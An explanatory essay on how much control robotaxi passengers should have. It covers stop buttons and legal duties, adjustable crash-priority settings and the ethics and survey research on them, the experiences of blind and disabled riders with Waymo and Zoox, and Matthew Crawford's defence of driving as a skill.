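AAMVA wants to preserve manual brakes for passengers and the emergency services. Police officers and firefighters have always been able to move or secure a car by hand, and they may most need to do so when its software has failed. UA.News reports that Tesla's substitute is to let emergency workers move a Cybercab from its touchscreen after showing identification to a camera on the car. That may work well at a minor collision, but a manual control might be better if the car has lost power or its cabin is full of smoke.

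For passengers, the best argument for a stop control is that they can be in danger from something the car's sensors do not detect, even when the software drives flawlessly. The consortium's examples are a fire in the cabin, one passenger threatening another, a collapsing bridge and an earthquake.

Passengers could still misuse the button. The consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement and a control that takes two movements to operate. Each of these makes accidental use less likely, but also makes the button a little harder to use in a real emergency, especially for a passenger with limited hand movement. A violent passenger could also use the button to trap a victim at the roadside, so when the car stops, it should unlock its doors and connect both passengers to a person.

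Passengers may also have a right to leave, whether or not leaving makes them safer. English law has tended to limit any such right. In *Herd v Weardale Steel* (1915), miners who considered their work unsafe asked to come up before the end of their shift. Their employer made them wait, even after the lift was free. The House of Lords held that this was not false imprisonment, because the men had gone down on agreed terms. Lord Haldane compared them to a passenger on an express train, who cannot demand to be let out whenever the train stops at a signal.

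The comparison with a train works for a robotaxi on a motorway, where a passenger can reasonably be expected to wait for the next exit, but it works badly on an ordinary street. Train doors stay shut partly because stopping for one person delays hundreds of others and the track is dangerous. A robotaxi carrying a single party can usually stop within a minute with little inconvenience to anyone, as a taxi driver would. A passenger who boards has agreed to a short and reasonable delay, and only a very clear contract would show that they had agreed to more.

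Passengers can have this right without a brake pedal, as long as the car must stop at the next safe place when they ask and the doors then open. Waymo's "Pull over" button already comes close, but it is only a feature of the service, and Waymo can change it more easily than a legislature could change a legal right.

### Does a right to stop create a duty?

*Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the trade publication WardsAuto, compares a robotaxi's emergency controls with those in a lift. The rider can stop the lift or call for help, but is not responsible for supervising it. Similarly, railways may penalise passengers who pull the emergency handle without good reason, but they don't expect passengers to do the guard's job.

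British law would support this for robotaxis. A stop button could not make Nadia the user-in-charge of her taxi, because that role exists only when the self-driving feature is designed to have a user-in-charge. English criminal law also imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. If she saw the taxi heading for a cyclist and did not press the button, she would normally commit no crime, even if her inaction was seriously wrong.

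Section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who deliberately fail to help in an accident or common danger when help is necessary and they can reasonably be expected to give it. A passenger who saw the cyclist in time and knew about the button but chose not to press it could be committing this offence.

Any duty the passenger has to use the button comes from a general obligation to help people in danger, and would apply equally to a bystander with a remote control. The button makes it possible for the passenger to help. In practice, giving somebody a button still exposes them to blame they would otherwise have avoided, but this burden is small if the duty covers only dangers they actually recognised.

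If passengers had a legal duty to act on dangers they should have noticed, as well as those they did notice, fear of prosecution would encourage nervous passengers to stop the car whenever they were unsure. It is safer to punish malicious use of the stop button, excuse honest mistakes, and leave a passenger's failure to press it to the ordinary law on helping others.

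## Letting passengers choose the car's crash priorities

A stop button helps only a passenger who notices the danger and reacts within seconds. Some philosophers and lawyers would let passengers choose, when they buy the car or set off, how the software should weigh their own safety against other people's if a crash becomes unavoidable. Passengers would still have no operational control, but the car would carry out their decision.

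### The tunnel and the hospital

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argued for letting passengers choose the car's crash priorities. In his example, your car is driving you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

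Millar thinks the tunnel case has no correct answer that a designer could install in every car. For the person inside, it is an end-of-life decision, and medicine generally leaves such decisions to the patient. Someone with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should attempt resuscitation. Millar says designers who settle the tunnel case for everybody act paternalistically, as doctors do when they impose their own answer on a patient. A very old driver might always choose to save the child, while a devoted animal lover might swerve even for a deer. The car would then be what Millar's *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) calls a moral proxy, because it would carry out somebody's moral choice for them.

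Under the proposal, designers would ask passengers only about serious matters, as doctors do with patients. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar also thinks it would be absurd to allow a program that swerves only to avoid males.

The comparison with medicine works well when only the passenger's own life is at stake. A patient who refuses resuscitation gives up only their own chance of survival. But no hospital lets a patient claim the last ventilator ahead of a child who also needs it, and a passenger who chooses to hit a child is making a similar claim. So the comparison supports a right to give up the car's protection much better than a right to be protected at the child's expense. Millar could reply that somebody has to decide and that designers have no special authority. That is true, but a legislature could decide instead, and it can hear from the child's parents as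 well as the car's owner.

### How an ethical knob would work

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control with three settings. On "altruist", the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and on "egoist", it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. On "impartial", every life counts equally and the car takes the course that kills the fewest people. Passengers could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when they had a child on board.

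These settings assume the car can predict with certainty who will die. A real car would have only probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also propose a continuous dial. Setting the dial to *x* gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and a stranger's a weight of 1 − *x*. For each possible course, the software multiplies the weight of the person at risk by their chance of dying, then takes the course with the lower result.

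Suppose Nadia sets the dial to 0.6, so that her life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Her car can swerve, with a 50% chance of killing her, or go straight, with a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves because that risk is lower. Other risks or settings can change the result.

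| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Goes straight |

The second and third rows describe the same emergency. An impartial car would have swerved, but Nadia's car heads towards the pedestrian because she mildly favours herself. In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave the limit on selfishness to each legal system.

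The software also multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. With four passengers at 0.30 each and two pedestrians at 0.36 each, the totals are 1.2 and 0.72, so the car goes straight.

### What the knob does to legal responsibility

Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious and present danger, provided that they did not cause the danger, could not otherwise avoid it and acted proportionately. A human driver who stays on course to avoid dying in a swerve may be able to use this defence of necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer faces no such danger, so the defence may not apply. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let a programmer decide in advance to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

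"The Ethical Knob" argues that letting passengers set the car's crash priorities with a knob puts them in the same legal position as the driver of an ordinary car, because their own lives are at stake. A passenger might escape punishment but still have to pay damages, and insurers would presumably charge more for selfish settings. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, the manufacturer would be liable along with the passenger.

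The argument from necessity is the weakest part of the proposal, because someone who sets the knob before a trip is not in present danger. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes another of the driver's excuses, that staying on course merely lets people die, whereas swerving would kill someone. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should remove that excuse but not necessity. The knob would also fit awkwardly with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which protects Nadia from prosecution for how her car drives partly because she has no say in it.

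### Why free choice might make everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want one mandatory setting that minimises deaths. They argue that letting people choose would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated.

In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars. Two people are in one car and one is in the other, each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, and the occupants of one car have to die. If both cars minimise deaths, the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own occupants, the people who survive are in the car that can avoid the crash at the other's expense. If each car is equally likely to be the one that can, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths.

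Each person therefore has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory setting and a one-in-two chance if everyone is selfish. The table adds cases in which one of the three, Johanna, chooses differently from the others. It shows her chance of dying, assuming that her choice governs whichever car she is in.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
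| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer if she protects herself, whatever the others do. The others can reason the same way, so everybody ends up with a one-in-two risk when they could have had one in three.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, share this worry. They cite research in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments should set the rules and, if necessary, use incentives or even coercion to get people to accept them.

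The example leaves out pedestrians. Selfish settings would shift risk onto them, and they have no settings of their own to change in response. This makes free choice look even worse. But the prisoner's dilemma arises only if people would choose selfishly, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What people in Britain and Japan say they would choose

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues ran an online survey of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. They asked participants to imagine that in ten years driverless cars would be safer than ordinary cars and cost the same. Participants could choose a car that always saved its occupants, always saved pedestrians, saved the greater number or picked at random.

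| Preferred setting for their own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

Fewer than a quarter of participants in either country chose the selfish setting. But when they imagined that a young relative would often be in the car, 57% in the UK and 40.2% in Japan chose to save the occupants. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, support for saving pedestrians rose to 50% in the UK and 74.3% in Japan.

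*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports a similar effect when participants were told which role to imagine. In the first experiment, 325 people judged crashes in which a car could kill either its single passenger or one to ten pedestrians. Those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but they became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose.

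Takaguchi and colleagues also asked whether people would buy a car if all cars had to use the same crash setting. Before they mentioned crash settings, 74% of British and 82% of Japanese participants said they were likely to buy one. If every car had to protect its occupants, the British figure fell to 47%, and a rule to save the most people received about the same average score. In Japan, 60% would buy a car under a rule to save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox", because a rule meant to save lives could lead to deaths by discouraging people from buying safer cars.

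Invented numbers can show how strong this argument could be. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill 90% fewer, roughly the reduction in accidents that the survey described. If 47% of drivers switched, 577 people would die. In the UK survey, 77% were willing to buy a self-driving car under at least one of the three possible rules. If letting people choose the rule persuaded all of them to switch, 307 would die. Even if selfish choices doubled the deaths caused by self-driving cars, the total would be only 384.

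The 77% figure is the weak point because participants answered on the assumption that every car would follow the same rule. They did not say whether they would still buy one if a neighbour's car might protect its occupants at their family's expense. People also don't always buy what they say they would. Robotaxi passengers don't buy a car, so a fleet might lose few customers under a mandatory setting that most people never thought about.

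Savulescu co-wrote both the 2021 argument against free choice and the 2022 survey, which favours it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply at different times. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could let people choose at first, then impose a single setting once self-driving cars have largely replaced ordinary ones.

### Should the person who takes the ride take the risk?

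Minimising deaths treats everyone at the scene alike. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, objects that some of them may be responsible for the danger. Suppose three students racing each other home jump over a wall in front of a lorry, and the driver can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not, even though steering at him would save more lives, because the students created the danger and the man did not. If the three were marathon runners who had followed misleading signs onto an open road, they would not be responsible in the same way, and saving the greater number would be right.

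Kauppinen applies this to Jerry, a careful man whose well-maintained self-driving car suddenly veers towards a woman sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to travel in a way he knew could endanger others, and the sunbather made no comparable choice. He is therefore liable to some harm, meaning he would not be wronged if more of the risk fell on him. The car could reflect this by using a lottery with a four in five chance of putting his life at risk and a one in five chance of putting hers at risk.

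Kauppinen's argument is partly a reply to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who think a user whose car crashes is merely unlucky. He agrees that bad luck is no reason to blame the user, but thinks it is still fairer for the person who took the risk to bear the burden. He would let users choose a setting that sacrifices them, but not one that guarantees their survival. He thinks it is reasonable to ask users to accept a tiny chance of dying in a rare emergency.

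The argument is persuasive for an adult who goes out for a Sunday drive, but less so for other passengers. On Kauppinen's account, people are responsible for a danger only if they acted voluntarily, could have known about the risk and had a reasonable alternative. A child whose parents booked the ride meets none of these conditions, and someone who has no other way to reach a hospital may not meet the last. A rule that always put more of the risk on passengers would therefore sometimes put it on people who are not responsible for the danger. The company that sent the car also chose to create the risk, and profits from it, but it cannot be physically harmed in a crash.

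Kauppinen sees a similar difficulty with people outside the car. Software is poor at telling reckless students from lost runners, and he counts this as a reason to keep human drivers in crowded places, even though more people might die overall.

### The German rules

Germany's 2017 Ethics Commission set out rules for unavoidable crashes that would restrict what passengers could choose. It said that true dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to standardise. It prohibited software from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also rejected offsetting victims against each other, though it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

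The 2021 law on driverless cars requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not specify whether a car should save the greater number of people. A 2022 decree added that when a car can save its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not rank the outsiders' safety below the occupants'. A European Union regulation from the same year contains a similar rule.

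An egoist setting would break these rules, but an altruist one might not. The Ethics Commission said that nobody has to sacrifice themselves for others, but a passenger who chooses the altruist setting does so voluntarily. This roughly matches Kauppinen's position and the valid part of the medical comparison. However, a parent who chose the altruist setting would also be choosing it for the child in the back seat.

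### Rare crashes and everyday driving

A common objection is that real cars will hardly ever face a choice like the tunnel. A car that has time to calculate whom to hit usually has time to brake, and it can seldom predict the outcome of either course. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, asks whether it helps at all to compare real crashes with philosophers' stories about runaway trolleys. A large fleet may still eventually meet even a very unusual emergency, but a knob for such emergencies would give most passengers a say in something that will never happen to them.

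*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no crash setting, whether personal or mandatory. But a car without one still has to decide how fast to drive and how much room to leave. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic, and that simple rules such as "hit the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions this raises. For example, when a car moves left to give a cyclist more room, it moves closer to oncoming traffic.

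The choice of speed can determine whether a car hits someone. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph the car stops about half a metre short of the child. At 30 mph it hits the child at about 18 mph. The lower speed protects the child more than any crash setting could, and it would add at most 72 seconds to the three-mile trip from the station to the hospital.

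Passengers could reasonably have some say in speed, following distance and how much room the car leaves when passing. A passenger who feels sick may want a gentler ride, and one who cycles may want to give cyclists more space. But a passenger in a hurry might choose a faster setting that puts pedestrians at greater risk at every crossing. Millar and Kauppinen both distinguish serious choices from minor ones. A slightly higher speed seems minor on any single trip, but over millions of trips it could kill more people than all tunnel dilemmas combined.

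A sensible compromise would let passengers make the car more cautious than its default but not less. Even this needs limits, because a very slow car is dangerous on a motorway, and giving a cyclist more room may leave less for an oncoming motorcyclist. Within those limits, passengers may be willing to accept some risk. In a representative German survey that Krügel reports, participants were prepared to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Krügel suggests that the conflict between self-interest and the common good may be weaker when people distribute risks than when they choose who dies.

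### Whose decision is it?

Choosing in advance has an advantage over driving because the owner has time to think, talk to their family and reach a decision they would stand by. A human driver in the tunnel would react in panic, and the result might have little to do with what they believed. If the car carried out the owner's decision, the owner would have exercised moral agency, even if they were asleep at the time.

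A robotaxi passenger who taps "impartial" on a screen at the kerb would exercise little agency, because they would not know what risks the software might estimate or how a weight of 0.6 differed in practice from 0.5. A passenger who leaves the default alone has hardly made a choice. In the survey, many people changed their minds when asked to picture a relative in the car. A choice that depends on who comes to mind at the time is a weak basis for blaming someone for a death, even though caring more about a relative is a good reason for choosing differently.

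After a fatal crash, the company could defend itself by saying that the car had only followed the passenger's instructions. Takaguchi and colleagues accept that owners might become morally responsible for deaths, and perhaps liable for damages, but think it important that people can take responsibility for how they use artificial intelligence.

People who choose a car's crash setting should be responsible only for that choice. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian because its owner chose a setting that puts their own life first. The owner should answer for that choice, and the company should answer for the brakes, since the setting did not cause the emergency. If responsibility is divided this way, an informed owner could fairly be allowed to accept more risk for the sake of others. For a robotaxi passenger, a crash setting would mostly shift blame from the company to the customer,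 whereas a button for a slower ride would give them a say in something that happens on every trip.

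## Blind and disabled riders who gain control over their travel

In October 2015, Steve Mahan rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a Google car without a steering wheel or pedals, according to KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016). People who argue about crash settings and stop buttons usually have in mind a person who gives up driving, but Mahan had been legally blind since 2004 and already couldn't drive.

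Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls Mahan's trip the first fully driverless ride on public roads. He had ridden in Google's cars before, with a test driver and a police escort in 2012, and in a closed car park in 2014. On this trip he was alone in a car for the first time in 12 years.

Mahan had no operational control, and nobody else could have taken over because the car had no steering wheel. But his usual alternatives gave him little control of any kind. *Blind man chosen as first person to test Google's driverless car* (Bloom, 2016) reported that he lived two miles from the nearest bus stop and relied on a transport service for disabled people when his family was at work. A car that came whenever he wanted would let him decide when and where to go, which is the strategic control that most drivers take for granted. One demonstration ride could not give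 him that, since Google picked the city and presumably the route, but today's robotaxis come closer.

### No driver to say no

Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder, sometimes travels for an hour across San Francisco Bay just to ride in a Waymo. In The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), he describes a feeling of "actually having the control", by which he means playing his own music and feeling as if the car were his. This control matters because Brunt had never been alone in a car before Waymo came to San Francisco, while drivers have that privacy every day without noticing it.

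Many blind riders value the absence of a driver because ride-hailing drivers have refused to take them. Claire Stanley, who travels with a guide dog, calls these refusals a "weekly, if not daily, indignity" in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* (2025). A blind organiser in Tampa told WLRN's *Are Waymo's driverless cars the next step in accessibility?* (2026) that some drivers turn people away merely for carrying a white cane. *DOJ sues Lyft alleging discrimination against riders with disabilities* (Fingerhut, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department sued Lyft in November 2026, alleging that it fails to stop drivers from refusing riders with service animals or folding wheelchairs. Lyft rejects the accusation and says that it can ban drivers who do this. A similar suit against Uber is continuing.

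The freedom that lets a taxi driver pull over for a sick passenger also lets a driver leave a blind rider behind because of a guide dog. "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no," Stanley says in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted.

Robotaxis fail blind riders in other ways. Jordan Moon commutes 14 miles to work in Phoenix by Waymo and describes the trip in the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*. He starts the ride from his phone, and the car announces street names as it turns. But he needs sighted help to use the car's touchscreen or adjust his pickup point on the map, and Waymos have left him in alleys, beside dumpsters and across a busy street from his destination. Moon is a skilled cane user and has always found his way, but choosing a destination is worth much less to someone who recently lost their sight if the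 car stops on the wrong side of the road.

Zoox's vehicle seems to be harder to use. According to the accessibility company Evinced, a blind rider, Lucy Greco, got in and waited for spoken instructions that never came. The button to start the trip was on a screen she had no obvious way to find.

Waymo has given money to some disability organisations and uses blind riders' stories in its publicity, and Moon acknowledges that the company has sponsored Federation events. This is no reason to doubt that these riders enjoy their trips, especially as Moon is blunt about the faults. But such accounts are less likely to include people who gave up on the app or could not afford the fares. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and partially paralysed, says in the article that The Star reprinted that she would use only Waymo if it did not cost her almost three times as much. On average, Waymo costs about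 30% more than other ride-hailing services.

### When the driver was the help

In The Progressive's *When You Take Away the Drivers* (2026), a wheelchair user explains that a driver lowers the ramp and then straps the chair down so it cannot roll. Without someone to strap the chair down, a driverless car is useless to the writer even if it has a ramp.

Most robotaxis are not wheelchair-accessible. No wheelchair-accessible car meets Waymo's specifications, and Zoox's purpose-built vehicle cannot take a wheelchair, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). Nevada requires driverless car companies to provide an accessible vehicle on request, and most of them pay a human-driven service to do it. Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state in August 2026 to halt Waymo's launch there because the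 company had no such arrangement. She also said that these human-driven services can cost more and take longer to arrive. Waymo said it would comply with the law.

A driver is an obstacle for Stanley, but the writer in The Progressive needs a driver's help to make the trip. A company could replace that help with an attendant, or perhaps with an automatic ramp and restraint, but until it does, automation gives only some disabled people more choice. It could even leave wheelchair users worse off. Streetsblog USA points out that robotaxis draw passengers and fares away from public transport, which wheelchair users can board.

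### Why respecting autonomy gives two answers

Santoni de Sio and Fossa find three dimensions of personal autonomy in a 2020 report by experts the European Commission appointed. The first is deciding how the car drives, which covers Michon's tactical and operational levels. The second is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and the third is having a say in transport policy.

The first dimension of autonomy favours partial automation, which leaves part of the driving to the person inside. Some driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, reflect what a person cares about. When software makes these decisions, it bypasses that person's judgement. The person could choose settings beforehand, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that such indirect control is enough.

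The second dimension of autonomy concerns what people travel for, such as reaching jobs, friends and doctors. People who cannot drive depend on others or pay more to get there. Sharing the driving with software would not help them, because someone who cannot see well enough to drive cannot take over either. Shared driving is also of little use to someone who wants to work or rest on the journey, since they have to keep watching the road. A car that respects this kind of autonomy should therefore need nothing from its passengers.

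In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) calls this "a conflict of autonomies". An engineer told to respect autonomy could build either car and claim to have followed that instruction.

The conflict is sharper for a single car than for a society, which can have both kinds of car. Mahan's ride took nothing away from a neighbour who likes to drive. Problems arise when one rule has to cover every car, such as a requirement that someone on board be fit to take over the driving. Even the second dimension does not always favour full automation, because Santoni de Sio and Fossa accept that driving is part of a good life for some people.

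The conflict also looks narrower when researchers ask blind people what they want to control. In *Autonomous is Not Enough*, Fink, Chen and colleagues asked 23 blind and visually impaired people to imagine a car that would take them anywhere safely without their help. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control different parts of the trip. Changing the route scored 4.9, and starting and stopping scored 4.7. Speed, following distance and manoeuvres such as turning scored significantly lower, although every average was above 3. One participant wanted control "even just for the sense of it". Former drivers did not care significantly more about control than people who had never driven.

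In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision Australians for rides in a people carrier whose driver stayed silent to imitate a driverless car. Throughout the trip, participants wanted a say in detours and delays. They did not ask to drive, though a few liked the idea of sitting in the driver's seat.

Both studies are small, and neither involved a real driverless car. Still, a fully automated car could give these people nearly everything they asked for, including some choice over speed and following distance. It cannot let them do the steering and braking themselves, and the first two dimensions conflict mainly over this.

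Somebody still has to decide which cars to allow and on what terms, and the third dimension concerns that decision. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that if carmakers and technology companies design automated cars for wealthy, able-bodied drivers, everyone else is unlikely to get the promised gains. At a hearing in Washington, D.C., in July 2026, a wheelchair user complained that a bill to allow driverless cars did not require any of them to be accessible, which would leave disabled people to sue for access later. Waymo consults organisations of blind people, which has probably improved its app. But a company can choose whom to consult, and blind riders cannot speak for wheelchair users.

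### Riders who cannot press the button

A blind passenger may be able to press a stop button but not find it, particularly if it is an image on a flat screen. They may also miss the reason for pressing it. A blind rider in Slade's seat would have felt the car speed up but might not have known that the lane was closed. But blind people notice a lot about driving. According to The Peninsula, Mahan said that a passenger with closed eyes can tell whether the driver is good, and that Google's cars drove like a very good one.

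A ten-year-old can find the button but may not know whether it is safe to use in the middle of a motorway. On a school bus the driver makes that judgement, and a company that carries unaccompanied children needs a person to do the same.

A rider who is asleep or unconscious cannot use any control, however it is designed. A passenger named Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, according to *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

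Austin's emergency services call these passengers "sleepers" and received 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months in the city. Only about 3% of the calls ended with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. When the remote worker cannot tell whether a passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers have to treat the call as a possible heart attack.

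A taxi driver would have tried to shake Kasendar awake. Without a driver, the city sends an emergency crew that somebody else may need more urgently. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times that companies have less reason to solve such problems when others take responsibility for them. But about three of those 99 passengers did need a hospital, so discouraging the calls would be a mistake. Waymo could instead send its own staff to wake passengers who are clearly breathing, and leave the ambulances for the rest.

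None of these passengers endangered anyone on the road. The car had driven Kasendar home, which is much better than a tired person driving himself.

### Should passengers have to be able to intervene?

A law that required passengers to be able to use a stop control would exclude some people, whereas a law that only required the car to have one would not. A rule that every passenger must be fit to drive would exclude Mahan, Brunt and Moon, who have the most to gain. H.R. 4419, a bill in the US Congress, would stop states from requiring a driving licence to use a Level 4 or 5 car, and the National Federation of the Blind regards this as a civil rights protection.

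A passenger who cannot respond is in more danger when the software fails, and this is the best argument for requiring passengers to be able to respond. But a blind adult can weigh that danger against the alternatives, which include staying at home or getting into a stranger's car. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said that blind people put their trust in somebody else every day. The passenger's consent cannot justify extra danger to people outside the car. But a robotaxi that is safe for pedestrians only when its passenger is alert and sighted is not ready to carry sighted passengers either, since they may be reading.

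Airlines sensibly reserve the seats beside emergency exits for people who are able and willing to help, and the cabin crew look after everyone else. A robotaxi has no crew, so the company needs another way to look after passengers who can't help.

Blind riders' experience supports cars that do not depend on their passengers, but it gives no reason to remove passengers' means of stopping the car. Mahan managed without a stop control, but starting and stopping ranked second only to the route in Fink and colleagues' survey.

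Making those controls accessible looks feasible. Waymo has said it is developing Braille labels for starting the ride, pulling over and calling for help. Ma and colleagues' participants mostly preferred to use their voices, but some passengers cannot speak, so the car also needs a button that people can find by touch. Fink and colleagues tested hand gestures with spoken replies, and all eight participants managed to redirect an imaginary car at a junction. The test is poor evidence about emergencies, because participants chose a route without danger or time pressure and a researcher triggered the replies by hand.

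Passengers also need to know what is happening. Ma and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to ask why the car had braked hard, but they disliked constant commentary. One felt that descriptions of things he could neither see nor act on were almost mocking. Another worried about not finding a way out if the doors stayed locked after a crash. The car should be able to announce that the doors are unlocked and which side is clear of traffic.

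For passengers who cannot use any control, the duty has to fall on the company. Texas is introducing rules that require robotaxi operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state acted after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, but the plan could also cover who checks on a passenger who does not answer, how soon, and who pays for the ambulance.

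## Matthew Crawford's defence of driving as a skill

Blind riders gain a lot from driverless cars partly because they have no driving to give up. Most adults drive, and the American political philosopher Matthew Crawford thinks giving it up would make their lives worse even if every trip ended safely.

Crawford is also a motorcycle mechanic, and by the time he wrote *Why We Drive* (2020) he had spent eight years rebuilding a rusted 1975 Volkswagen Beetle. The book moves between philosophy, demolition derbies and desert races, so readers have to assemble the argument themselves. It goes roughly like this:

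1. Part of living well is acting skilfully on a world that resists you and can surprise you.
2. Driving is one of the few skills with real stakes that most adults practise.
3. Drivers also share the road by predicting and making room for one another, which is a form of self-government.
4. Self-driving cars turn drivers into passive passengers and hand their decisions to companies.
5. So when self-driving cars replace human driving, people lose something valuable, however safe the cars are.

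The conclusion is only that there is a loss. Other benefits might still outweigh it or make up for it.

### A muddy trail and a Roman junction

Crawford opens the book on a dirt bike in the woods of Richmond, Virginia. In *The Upside of Risk*, published in First Things, he describes picking his way between rocks, roots and creek crossings at 15 miles an hour, with his mind at its limit. When he tries something slightly beyond what he is confident he can do and it works, he feels "existentially justified". Pursuing this feeling sent him to the emergency room four times in one year.

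Crawford also cites experiments in which cats and rats that moved themselves had better health and cognition than animals that were carried. Joshua Pauling, who admires the book, admits in Public Discourse (2020) that how far this applies to people is debatable, and he doubts that a cab ride does hidden damage. Pauling is probably right, since a passenger has the rest of the day to move around.

In *Skilled Perception, Authenticity, and the Case Against Automation*, Zoller (2017) defends the first premise better by arguing that a skill lets people perceive things the unskilled miss. Automating the skill therefore closes off a small part of the world. London's black-cab drivers, whom Crawford admires, are a good example. According to *The freedom of driving* (Appleyard, 2020), they memorise 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross. They presumably notice shortcuts that a driver following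 a satnav does not.

To support the third premise, Crawford describes a rush-hour junction in Rome. Drivers get through the apparent chaos by paying close attention and anticipating one another, as recounted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books. Pedestrians there seem to learn the same habits. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts residents, who cross a busy Roman street calmly, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash.

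Crawford also finds self-government in a Nevada desert race. According to *The End of History and the Fast Man* in The New Atlantis, the racers kept to a strict, honour-system speed limit through the town of Caliente to stay on good terms with its residents.

His German example is more awkward for his argument. The Nazis abolished speed limits in the 1930s, expecting a chivalrous "traffic community" to make them unnecessary, but road deaths soared and the limits were back by 1939 (Gray, 2020, *The case for taking more risks*). Today much of the autobahn has no limit, yet Germany has one of the world's lowest rates of road deaths. Crawford concludes that trust between drivers has to grow slowly and that no government can impose it. But many people died before that trust developed, and the government restored legal limits in the meantime.

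### What automation takes away

Crawford thinks drivers start to lose their involvement in driving long before the steering wheel is removed. When he test-drove a 400-horsepower Audi, he felt that it took his gear changes as "a general statement of mood", to be considered later. Cruise control frees drivers from minding their speed, so their attention wanders. Engineers then add automatic distance-keeping, emergency braking and lane-keeping, each of which gives drivers less reason to pay attention, until any remaining human judgement comes to look like a fault in the system.

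Crawford believes that relying on a machine every day affects people's character by teaching them to defer to it. Overriding the machine takes confidence, which people gain through practice. Some Tesla users' experiences are consistent with this view. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* describes one user who had once been comfortable driving but now felt very uncomfortable when required to take over. Another borrowed a friend's ordinary car and was too scared to look away from the road. These interviews show lost confidence, but they did not measure skill, and a driver who is afraid to look away from the road may still be driving well.

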